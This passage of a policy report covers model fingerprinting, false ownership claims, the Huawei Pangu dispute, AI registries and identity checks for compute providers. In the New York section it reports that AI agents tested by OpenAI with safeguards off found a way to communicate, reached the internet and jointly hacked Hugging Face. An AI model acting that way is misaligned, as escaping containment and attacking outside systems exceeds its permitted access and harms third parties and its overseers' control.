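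The platform could also run a second test on the flagged models. If that test had the same error rates, it would keep about 980 derivatives and only two unrelated models. But this works only if the two tests make mistakes for different reasons. Zhang tried REEF, an earlier method that compares models' internal responses to the same text, on Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Meta and Alibaba developed these models separately, yet REEF gave some of their early layers a similarity above 0.8. Zhang suspects that models trained on tens of trillions of tokens come to represent text in similar ways. Another test of internal responses might well make the same mistake.

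A much stricter threshold seems to solve the problem. If the platform flags only models with a p-value below 10⁻⁸, it should expect 0.02 false flags, or about one in every 50 screenings of this size. Almost every flag would then be right. This figure rests on several assumptions:

- **The p-values are accurate even when they are tiny.** Similarity scores carry no such guarantee. If 27 unrelated pairs produce no false match, the true rate could still be about 10%. To confirm a rate of 10⁻⁸ by experiment, a tester would need about 300 million unrelated pairs without a single false match.
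- **Unrelated models had independent random starts.** Software generates the starting weights from a number called a seed. Zhang trained small models from the same seed on different datasets, and the test matched them. Two developers who used the same design, software and seed could therefore match without either having copied anything.
- **The platform makes one comparison per model.** If it checked each model against all 37 base models in Bin Adil and Aamir's database, it should expect 0.74 false flags instead of 0.02. If it compared all 2,000,000 models with one another, it would make about two trillion comparisons and get about 20,000 false flags.
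- **The test still detects 99% of derivatives.** This is plausible for the best tests on weights, because related models usually score far beyond the threshold. It is less plausible for tests on output. In Kuditipudi and colleagues' trial of more than 40 derivatives, at least six didn't reach a p-value of about 10⁻⁸.

None of these calculations allows for an accuser who wants a false match.

### When the accuser is dishonest

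In a false claim, someone presents a fingerprint as proof that another developer stole their model, when that developer actually trained its own model independently. The accuser might want to extract a payment, damage a competitor or get a model removed.

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 16 schemes for settling who owns a model and tested false claims against several of the best known. The claims succeeded against every scheme tested, including in a trial on Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-recognition service. All the trials used image classifiers, so the success rates may not carry over to language models. But the schemes' designers had paid much less attention to dishonest accusers than to dishonest suspects.

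A dated commitment prevents some of this fraud. The developer publishes a hash of the model and its fingerprint somewhere that records the date, without revealing the fingerprint. In a later dispute, the developer reveals the fingerprint and the judge checks it against the published hash. An accuser can then no longer invent a fingerprint to fit a rival's new model and claim that the fingerprint came first.

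Dated commitments also help with tests on weights. Because those tests can't show which model came first, a dishonest company could modify a rival's open-weight model and claim to have made the original. A dated hash of the rival's weights would show that the claim was false. Developers who sign their models through Sigstore already leave such a record in its public log.

However, a commitment doesn't stop an accuser who prepares the false evidence in advance. Liu and colleagues assumed that the accuser had committed to the fingerprint before the other model existed, and their false claims still succeeded.

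The choice of threshold can favor the accuser or the accused. A judge could train several independent models, measure how strongly they match the fingerprint, and set the threshold at the highest score. Few thieves would escape, but an innocent model might score slightly higher than the judge's examples and be wrongly flagged. The judge could instead make several copies of the accuser's model and use the lowest score among them, which protects the innocent but makes it easier for a stolen model to score below the threshold. Liu and colleagues consider an average of the two groups' scores the most sensible choice in practice. Whichever method the judge uses, Liu and colleagues want the judge to set the threshold before receiving any claims and apply it to all of them.

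*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting what can count as a fingerprint. The paper first confirms that false claims worked against three existing methods. In one trial, the attack reduced the average distance between unrelated models and the accuser's model from 0.131 to 0.093. Genuine copies averaged 0.108, so the unrelated models now looked more likely to be copies.

Under their remedy, the developer chooses a target signature, a fixed sequence of values that are each 1 or −1, and registers it with a trusted third party. The verifier then checks whether the suspect model reproduces that signature. This is stronger evidence than similar behaviour, because unrelated models can behave alike but are much less likely to reproduce a sequence fixed in advance. In their experiments, the scheme blocked every false claim, raised no false alarms on independent models and recognised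 every reused model. However, an error rate of 0.0% in a trial doesn't show that the rate is low enough to screen millions of models. The scheme also needs a verifier that both parties trust, and Shao and colleagues note that the law has no mature provisions for one.

### The Pangu dispute

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. Four days later an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub accusing Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group alleged that Huawei had used upcycling, which turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts by reusing its weights and training it further.

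*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) relied on the layer statistics described earlier, comparing the spread of the weights in four attention matrices.

| Attention matrix | Correlation between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|
| Query | 0.867 |
| Key | 0.928 |
| Value | 0.939 |
| Output | 0.973 |
| Average | 0.927 |

Yoon and colleagues compared 12 models and found that most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, and that the statistics barely changed in several documented derivatives. One was a Qwen model that Alibaba itself had upcycled, which made it a good comparison for the upcycling they accused Huawei of. The feed-forward layers of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also had similar statistics.

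Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, the lab said that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large-scale model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. The choice of chips has little bearing on the accusation, because a developer can continue training someone else's model on any suitable hardware.

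The accusers also pointed to a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". Huawei replied that it followed open-source licences and marked copyright statements clearly, as zhangxinyue reported in *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (2025). The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, and Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that Huawei acknowledged this in general terms. But a developer can use Qwen's code without using its weights, by training a model from randomly initialised ones.

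Commenters on Chinese forums objected that the spread of the weights was too crude a measure to prove copying. Someone took down the GitHub repository. Alibaba had not commented by 7 July, when zhangxinyue's article appeared.

Later research supports the commenters. In 2026, Chen and colleagues applied HonestAGI's measure to a larger set of models. Correlations between unrelated models overlapped substantially with those between different-sized models from the same series, even around 0.92, and two of the unrelated pairs in the earlier table scored above 0.95. A correlation of 0.927 therefore can't show on its own that Huawei copied Qwen. HonestAGI's 12 models formed only 66 pairs, some of them related, which was too few to show how often unrelated models score that high.

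Huawei and Alibaba had both published their models' weights, so other researchers could examine the same pair, although Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party could repeat the original analysis. In August 2025 Zhang, a researcher at Tsinghua University, got better evidence from a different test, which used the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token.

Zhang took the 101,486 tokens that appear in both models' vocabularies and calculated the rotation that best turned one model's lists into the other's. If the models were unrelated, this should be an arbitrary rotation that mixes all the dimensions together. If one came from the other, it should be close to a simple reordering of the dimensions, or to no change at all. A score c measures how close it is, and the p-value is roughly

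p ≈ n! × exp(−c²/2)

Here n is the number of dimensions, and n! is the number of ways to order them. Multiplying by n! corrects for the program's choice of the best-fitting order. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had a score of 3,862, and Zhang calculated a p-value of 10 to the power of −3,222,373. The attention and feed-forward layers also matched strongly. The test found no significant match between Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, or between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.

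The exponent is only a rough estimate. Zhang calls the formula coarse and warns that rounding errors could, in a bad case, halve the score. Even then, the p-value would be below 10 to the power of −790,000, far below the cutoff of 2 × 10⁻²³ that Zhang recommends for treating models as related.

The test can't establish who copied whom, but Qwen2.5-14B came out about nine months before Pangu Pro MoE. Zhang concludes that Huawei's model reuses Qwen's weights. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Huawei's denial, and HonestAGI was probably right about the models' relationship even though its published correlation didn't prove it. This is still one researcher's analysis, but Zhang says the method takes less than an hour on an ordinary PC, so a neutral laboratory could easily repeat it.

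### How much proof is enough

The right standard of proof depends on what happens if the match is false. A researcher looking for leads can tolerate a test that is right one time in three, because a false match only wastes some work. HonestAGI's correlation was a good reason to examine Pangu more closely. Publishing it as evidence of plagiarism required stronger proof, because the accusation reached the international press within days and Huawei had to answer it.

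Before taking a model down, a platform should look for a p-value that remains very small after correcting for the number of comparisons, and a second test based on a different feature of the models. It should also give the uploader a chance to reply. The platform needs to establish that the uploader broke a rule, since most licences for open-weight models allow some derivatives. Urgent cases are different because the platform can remove a file containing malicious software without knowing its lineage, and can restore a model it suspended by mistake.

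Developers sometimes withdraw a model without any formal process. In 2024, accusers claimed that Llama3-V was an uncredited derivative of an earlier model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. According to Zhang, they tested Llama3-V on rare oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing, and compared its answers with the corresponding modern characters. An unrelated model would be unlikely to have learned these inscriptions. Nasery and colleagues note that public scrutiny eventually led to Llama3-V's withdrawal.

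Before fining a company, a regulator should have a neutral laboratory repeat the test, with the method and threshold fixed before anyone sees the result. The laboratory should have measured the test's false-match rate on many unrelated models, including ones trained on similar data. Dated commitments or release records should show which model came first. Even with a perfect match, the regulator would still have to prove which company was responsible and what legal duty it had broken.

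A sanction against a whole company, such as a ban on doing business with it, calls for the strongest evidence because it can harm employees and customers who had nothing to do with the model, and governments may be slow to lift it. A fingerprint could help show that the model was copied, but the government would also need evidence of who in the company copied it and whether managers knew. The company's experts should be able to examine that evidence. The account records that Anthropic described in February 2026 might be strong enough, but only if someone independent of Anthropic could inspect them.

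## Registries of models and developers

A signature can lead an investigator to an account, and a fingerprint to an earlier model. To act on either, a regulator needs the name and address of someone it can take to court. Governments can collect these in advance by making developers register, as they do in many other industries. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of company registration. A company has to name an agent who can accept legal papers for it, so anyone who wants to sue knows where to deliver them.

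Some registries also track products. The US Food and Drug Administration keeps a database of medical devices in which each model and version has its own identifier, so that officials can follow a device throughout its life. An AI registry could list developers, models or both. Its designers have to decide who must register, what they must disclose, who can read the registry, and what happens to anyone who doesn't register.

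### Proposals for a national registry

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that each country register generative models somewhat more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Developers would confidentially tell the government each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, without handing over the weights or the data itself.

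The proposal would make it unlawful to deploy an unregistered large model or use its services. A bank buying a chatbot would therefore ask the developer for evidence of registration, and developers who did not register would lose their customers.

Hadfield and colleagues present registration as a light measure that need not bring other duties. But they want governments to be able to deregister a developer for inadequate or deceptive disclosures. If using an unregistered model is illegal, deregistration takes the model off the market, so registration would work rather like a revocable licence.

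Proponents also expect registration to separate scrupulous developers from those who deserve a closer look. This seems optimistic, because an official can notice a missing entry only after learning that the model exists and is large enough to need one. A published model file shows how many weights the model has, but not how much computing power was used to train it.

McKernon and colleagues, who include Hadfield, worked the idea out in detail. Under their design, a developer would register a model before releasing it to the public if it met any one of four conditions:

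- Training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, which are single calculations on numbers.
- The training data contained at least 10¹⁴ tokens.
- The model uses at least 10¹² weights at a time when it runs.
- Training took at least 10²³ operations, and the model either learned mainly from data in a high-risk field, such as biological sequences or cyberattacks, or has been shown to make dangerous work in such a field easier.

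A common rule of thumb for the number of operations is

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four to work out how to improve it. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, one of the largest open-weight models of 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on an estimated 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens. That gives about 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations, so the model would have fallen well short of the first condition. The thresholds were meant to exclude existing models and cover the next generation.

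Computing power is only a stand-in for what a model can do. McKernon and colleagues would have preferred to use tests of dangerous capabilities, but they judged the tests available in 2024 inadequate. They also expected developers to build more capable models with the same amount of computing power, so the computing thresholds would need regular revision.

Each entry would include the developer's legal name, registration or tax number, address and emergency contact, along with the name, status and release date of every version. It would also describe the model's size, architecture, training data, computing power, security, test results and openness. The main fields don't include the parent model, which is a notable gap for attribution. If that field were required, Cursor would have had to name Kimi K2.5 when it launched Composer 2, if Composer 2 had been large enough to register.

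It isn't obvious when an updated model needs a new entry. OpenAI's GPT-3 began as eight related models, and by 2024 at least fifty could carry the name. McKernon and colleagues would let a developer group similar models into a family and fully describe the most capable one. A new version would need its own full description if it exceeded the family's previous maximum in size, computing power or training data by, say, 20%. Other versions would usually need only a name. Developers would also confirm or correct their entries twice a year. The US Commerce Department had proposed quarterly reports, which McKernon and colleagues consider needlessly burdensome.

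The paper keeps the idea of making customers check that a model is registered. Officials would publish a searchable list of registered models, each with a unique identifier, and keep most other details confidential. Businesses could be fined for using a qualifying model without checking the list, and developers for failing to register. Fines for large companies would be a percentage of their turnover. The checking requirement would probably work best on phone makers, search engines and other companies that buy access to models and resell it. The paper sees little point in prosecuting individual users.

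### Registration in New York

New York has adopted a narrower scheme. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires large developers to register by 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the Department of Financial Services, runs the portal.

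The New York State Legislature defined a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer of such a model must register if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers don't have to register, but they must still publish basic information about their models and report serious incidents. Neither threshold depends on how dangerous a model is, so Z.ai's warning about GLM-5.3's hacking skills, for example, doesn't affect whether Z.ai must register.

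The registration clause, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires a statement with the following information:

- the developer's identity and every name it does business under
- its main address and the address of each office in New York
- its owners
- three contacts who can answer official inquiries

A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. A publicly traded developer only has to name owners of 50% or more, and many have no such owner. Developers renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of the model passes to someone else.

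The statement describes the developer, not its models, so unless DIGIT asks for more, it will not show which models a company has released. Developers publish each model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions in separate reports on their own websites. In these reports, large developers also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

New York's law is broader than the 2024 proposal in one respect. A large developer must have a current statement on file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, so the duty can apply to models that the public never sees. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) explains why such models matter. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents with the usual safeguards switched off. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research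 model. The agents found a way to communicate, gained access to the internet and together hacked into Hugging Face. Nobody outside OpenAI had the research model's files, so outsiders could not compare them with those of other models.

New York also requires large developers to send DIGIT summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law exempts these summaries and incident reports from public-records requests. It has no such exemption for registration statements, so the public might be able to obtain the ownership details in them, unless a general exemption for trade secrets or privacy applies. DIGIT must also publish the list of registered developers, without the names of their contacts.

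The law punishes false statements but doesn't require DIGIT to verify what developers submit, and confirming a registrant's identity requires separate checks. DIGIT is also new. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reports that the governor announced DIGIT's first full-time hire in September, although staff elsewhere in the department were already working on the law. The attorney general set up a separate enforcement unit in November and was still hiring for it.

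After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to register or to correct false information. A full year of fines would be $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. If a large developer fails to submit a required document, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. This seems to cover a missing registration statement, but no court has ruled on it yet. New York doesn't require customers to check the list, so an unregistered developer wouldn't automatically lose business, as it would under the two proposals.

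The law may not survive in its present form. The law firm DWT warns in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that the law could be a prime target for the Trump administration, which has directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome.

### Other American states, Europe and China

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups New York with California and Illinois as states that have enacted oversight of frontier AI through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's law creates a register of developers, whereas California's doesn't, though both have the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. DWT says that New York, unlike California, also gave its regulator broad power to write further rules.

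The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this level poses "systemic risk", meaning that its effects could spread widely across the EU. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, but can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate other models that it considers equally capable, and must publish a list of models with systemic risk.

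By the estimate above, a model like Llama 3.1-405B would exceed the European threshold almost fourfold but fall below New York's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that countries and American states disagree on key definitions and on which models to cover. Developers can therefore face different duties for the same model. McKernon and colleagues suggest that governments could recognise one another's registrations, but this would be hard while governments disagree about which models must be registered.

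The AI Act also provides for a database of high-risk systems, chosen by use rather than size. These include systems for education, law enforcement, migration and critical infrastructure. A small model that helps decide school admissions may need an entry, while a much larger general-purpose chatbot may not. McKernon and colleagues describe this database as mainly a contact directory, because other parts of the Act impose the safety requirements.

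China's system covers services that could influence public opinion. Rules announced in 2021 and later expanded require providers of certain algorithms, including those that generate content, to report their name, the algorithm's field of use and a self-assessment within ten days of launch. Providers of generative AI services open to the public also file separately with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice they need to complete this filing before launch, which makes it closer to a licence than to New York's registration. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. These figures count services, so one model can account for several entries.

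### Who in the bank fraud would appear

Probably none of the parties in the invented fraud would have had to register the chat model in New York or notify the European Commission about it.

The quantized model runs on a laptop, so the original was probably fairly small. If it had 8 billion weights and the company trained it on 15 trillion tokens, training took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations by the rule of thumb. The European threshold is roughly 14 times higher, and New York's is 139 times higher. New York registers developers, so the company might still be on its list because of a larger model. The investigator would then have the company's address and the names of its owners, but a company that releases models under its own name is easy to find anyway.

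| Party | New York's register | Notification to the European Commission | China's filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original company | Only if it has also trained a much larger model and has enough revenue | Not for this model | If it offers the model as a public service in China |
| Fine-tuner | No | No | If it offers its version as a public service in China |
| Quantizer | No | No | No, if it only converts the file |
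| Uploader | No | No | Probably not, if it only posts the file |

The investigator would most like to find the fine-tuner, because it weakened the model's refusals. If the fine-tuner used 100 million tokens of customer-service conversations, the training would have taken about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The fine-tuner would have needed about 50,000 times as much computing power to pass that threshold.

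A larger base model wouldn't necessarily change the result in New York. The law counts the computing power used for both original training and later fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned frontier model might also qualify as a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". DWT concludes that companies that only use, host or license other people's models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers. A fine-tuner does more than this, so its status is arguable, but it would not have to register unless its revenue exceeded $500 million.

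The 2024 proposal might reach further, because its thresholds apply to models. On a literal reading, a derivative of a qualifying model also took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, so whoever fine-tuned or quantized it would have to register it. The paper elsewhere requires every registrant to have a legally recognised entity, which an anonymous hobbyist doesn't have. A government that applied the rule literally would also receive a great many entries, because popular models have many derivatives.

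Lowering the thresholds would catch more of these parties but could fill the registry with thousands of low-risk models, which McKernon and colleagues wanted to avoid. Paperwork that OpenAI would hardly notice could also discourage someone who fine-tunes models as a hobby.

### Connecting an entry to the files

Even if the company had registered its model, the investigator would still have to show that the seized file came from that model. New York's law doesn't require hashes, signatures or fingerprints. An incident report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. Developers will presumably name the model but could leave out the version.

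The European and Chinese registries come a little closer to linking each entry to a specific system. The EU's database of high-risk AI systems requires each system's trade name and any further reference that allows people to identify and trace it. A hash would qualify, but so would an ordinary version number. China's regulator tells providers to display the filed model's name and filing number on their product or its information page. A customer can look up the number but can't tell whether the product runs on that model.

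The identifiers in the 2024 proposal have the same weakness if they are only printed on a product. McKernon and colleagues compare them with the certificates that websites use. A website's certificate is hard to misuse because the site must prove that it holds the matching private key each time someone connects. A printed logo or number has no such check, so an impostor can use one copied from a genuine product. McKernon and colleagues say the marks would have to resist counterfeiting but leave the method to future work.

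For models that people can download, a registry could use the signing methods that already exist:

1. The developer registers the public key or account that it uses to sign models.
2. For each release, it submits the version's name and the hash of its signed manifest.
3. The registry publishes these in a dated log from which nobody can delete entries.
4. A user checks the downloaded files against the manifest, and the manifest against the log.

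The user would then know which registered company had released the files. Neither a signature from an unfamiliar account nor an entry without a hash can establish this. The log's dated entries would also help settle disputes over who made a model first. DIGIT could probably introduce this requirement without new legislation, because the law lets it decide what the registration statement must contain and consider further reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. A developer might object that the statement is supposed to describe companies, not files.

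Registering hashes would put few of a developer's secrets at risk. Nobody can reconstruct a model's weights from a hash, so a leak of the whole log would reveal little beyond the existence and timing of unreleased versions. The registry could keep those entries confidential until release. Frequent updates are a more practical problem, because each one needs a new hash. However, the 2024 proposal already requires developers to report the name of every new version, and their software could submit the hash at the same time. The registry could still require full descriptions only for major changes.

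The stronger objection is that hashes would help in few cases. The quantized file in the bank fraud would match nothing in the log. A hash check would have exposed the fake OpenAI Privacy Filter only if the genuine model were registered, and that model is probably far too small for any of these registries to include. Customers of a closed model would have no files to check. An inspector with access to the company's servers could compare the files there with the log, but would also need to confirm that those servers were the ones answering customers.

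To recognise derivatives, a registry would need reference material for a lineage test. This is easy to obtain for open-weight models. For closed models, the developer would have to hand over the weights, its most valuable secret, and a government archive of the leading companies' weights would attract thieves and foreign intelligence services. Hadfield and colleagues rejected collecting weights even for their confidential registry. The secret questions and keys used to check planted fingerprints are less valuable, but a leak could help thieves remove or evade the fingerprints.

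A summary of the weights, such as their largest singular values, would reveal less than the full weights. But tests on such summaries don't give exact error rates, as the best tests on full weights do. If the summaries were public, a developer could also keep altering a copied model until it no longer matched the original's summary.

A registry could avoid most of these risks by storing only the hash of a closed model's weights and requiring the developer to keep the weights. If a dispute arose, a neutral laboratory would run the lineage test on the developer's premises, after checking the weights against the registered hash to make sure the developer hadn't substituted another model. The developer could still claim to have lost the weights, so the government would need to require developers to keep them for a fixed period and penalise those who didn't. New York already has a similar rule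 that requires developers who redact a published safety document to keep the full version for five years.

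## Checking a developer's identity

New York's regulator will receive a name and address from every large developer that registers, but the law doesn't require anyone to verify them. Signing keys and hub accounts can also carry unverified identities. A know-your-developer check links the account, key or registry entry to a real person or company. Banks have long done this under the name "know your customer", and most proposals for AI borrow from this practice.

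A check has force only where a developer needs something from someone who can refuse it. There are four main places where this happens.

| Checkpoint | What the developer wants | Who can avoid the check |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing provider | Rented chips | Developers who own enough chips |
| Model hub | A place to publish a model | Developers who share the files elsewhere |
| Owner of a closed model | Access to the model's answers | Developers who use open-weight models or go through a reseller |
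| Market entry | The right to supply a model in a country | Developers who don't do business there openly |

### A bank's check, applied to a developer

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out the fullest plan for adapting the banks' procedure. Under such a scheme, a cloud company would check the identity of a start-up that asked for several thousand chips to train a model.

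The cloud company first asks for proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and a list of directors. It also asks for the dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity document numbers of senior staff and owners. The start-up has probably given most of this to its bank already. A group of volunteers who met online has no certificate of incorporation, so one member would probably have to take responsibility for the others.

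Next, the cloud company compares the documents with government registries. This can show that a company exists, but an impostor may be using a real company's details, so the checker also needs evidence that the applicant represents it. To link the company to a signing key, the checker can send the applicant a random message to sign. Otherwise, a company could register someone else's key.

The third step is to find the people who own and control the company. Egan and Heim use a US definition, under which a beneficial owner is anyone who holds at least 25% of a company, directly or indirectly, or exercises substantial control over it. If a holding company owns 50% of the start-up and Maria owns 60% of the holding company, she indirectly owns 30% of the start-up and has to be identified. If five investors hold 20% each, none of them meets the ownership test, and the checker has to find out who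 runs the company.

Egan and Heim hoped a US register of beneficial owners, due to open in January 2024, would make it harder to hide who owns a company. But in March 2025 the Treasury's financial crimes agency, FinCEN, exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners. Banks still collect ownership details from business customers, but in November 2026 FinCEN proposed changes to the rules for this, including how often banks must ask, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).

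The cloud company then compares the names with official lists, such as the US list of people under sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts exports to particular organisations. This check would find Z.ai, which the US government added to the Entity List in January 2025 under its earlier name, Zhipu, but a new company with no history would pass. Egan and Heim suggest other warning signs, including unexplained funding and a request for far more computing power than today's leading models need.

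Finally, the cloud company watches for changes. The start-up might be sold, or it might say it is running a finished model while using chips in a pattern typical of training. The cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents, for how long and how they are connected, because it needs this information to fill the order and bill for it. It usually can't see what the customer is computing, and some services encrypt the work to prevent it from looking, so a false statement about the model's purpose could go unnoticed.

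### Rules for computing providers

Egan and Heim would reserve this full check for very large customers. They suggested an initial threshold equal to the computing used to train models like GPT-4, which would have covered only a handful of models in 2023. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so any customer near the threshold could afford the paperwork. The provider would add up each customer's chip-hours, issue warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off anyone who reached it without passing the check.

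A fixed threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers have split their money between days or accounts. A model developer could similarly train for a month with one cloud company, save the weights and continue with another. Splitting a job among several data centres at once is harder because training works best on chips with fast connections between them. Egan and Heim want providers to compare customer records to catch developers who split their training, and they suggest a cryptographic method that reveals only the customers two companies have in common. But competition law might restrict such sharing, so it would need careful design or new legislation.

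The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a broader but less demanding rule in January 2024. Its *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and make foreign resellers do the same. The bureau was mainly concerned about hackers who rented American servers, abandoned them after an attack and quickly rented others. Cloud companies had no standard set of customer information to collect, and normally asked for an email address and a payment method.

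Under the proposal, providers would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could assist cyberattacks. The National Law Review explains that they would have had to verify foreign customers' beneficial owners too. A foreign hacker who successfully posed as an American would escape this stricter check. Some commenters on an earlier version thought that skilled attackers would evade verification regardless. Lawfare warned that the rules could raise concerns abroad about privacy and the reach of American law.

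The proposal never became binding. President Trump revoked the executive order behind its AI reporting requirement in January 2025, although the 2021 order behind the identity checks remained. AGORA, a database of AI laws, listed the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy. A year later, a contributor to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology wrote that American cloud companies still had no binding duty to verify their customers. The contributor cited Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government and used Amazon's cloud service to access Nvidia chips it couldn't legally buy. Reuters discovered this from Chinese procurement documents.

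The export rules had left a gap for rented chips. Since 2009 the bureau had taken the view that providing computing power remotely was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau narrowed the gap with a rule it announced on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how the rule works. A supplier needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days to get a licence. A second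 part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. According to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this part if they file monthly reports.

The rule does require data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including on direct and indirect ownership, according to a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving the listed countries must identify their end users. Suppliers can't safely avoid asking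 who their customers are, because US export law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

But the rule is a poor substitute for a know-your-developer check. The licence depends on where a customer and its parent are based, so a data centre might confirm that a customer is British without learning much about the people behind it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

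The rule also applies only above a threshold of 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a rating that reflects a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100 chip has a rating of about 15,800, so a data centre or linked group of data centres could provide the listed companies with about 760 of them before crossing the threshold. At 40% of their maximum speed, 760 H100s could train the original chat model in the bank fraud in about four weeks. Training a model at New York's registration threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take them more than ten years. The threshold therefore allows the companies to train useful small models but makes it much harder to train the largest ones.

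Congress may extend export controls to cloud access. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would do this, and the Senate was considering the bill in spring 2026. The act would give cloud companies a strong reason to verify customers, since they would otherwise risk serving prohibited ones.

### Access to models, hubs and the European market

OpenAI introduced an identity check for business customers in April 2025. To use some of OpenAI's more advanced models through its programming interface, an organisation may need someone to submit a government-issued identity document from a supported country. At launch, one person's document could verify only one organisation every 90 days.

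That limit makes it harder to create accounts in bulk. Creating as many accounts as the roughly 24,000 fraudulent ones Anthropic described would take thousands of identity documents if each account belonged to a separate organisation. However, a reseller could pass the check once and let many people use its account. The check also links the account to a person who may be a junior employee or someone paid to lend their passport. Finding out who controls the organisation requires an ownership check like those banks do.

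Hugging Face displays a badge on the pages of organisations it has verified, but people can also upload models from unverified accounts. The badge can help users recognise a company's genuine page, but it doesn't help an investigator identify an uploader like Audnai, who never claimed to represent a company. Requiring identity documents from everyone would cover such uploaders. Google is taking this approach with Android app developers, but people who upload to a model hub could move to another site.

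A government can instead check developers when they enter its market. The EU's AI Act requires developers based elsewhere to appoint a representative in the EU before they supply a general-purpose model there. The representative confirms that the developer has prepared the required technical documents, and keeps them and the developer's contact details for ten years. It also answers questions from the European Commission's AI Office. If the representative believes the developer is breaking the Act's requirements, it must resign and inform the AI Office.

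The representative gives regulators someone within reach of European courts. It also has a reason to learn who its client is, because it takes on legal duties. But the Act doesn't require it to investigate the client's owners as a bank would.

A foreign developer is also exempt from needing a representative if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information about the architecture and use. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses systemic risk, so a developer like Z.ai would need a representative for a sufficiently large open-weight model. Audnai probably wouldn't need one for a version without safeguards, because removing refusals takes far too little computing power to make someone a provider under the Commission's guidelines.

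### How often dishonest applicants get through

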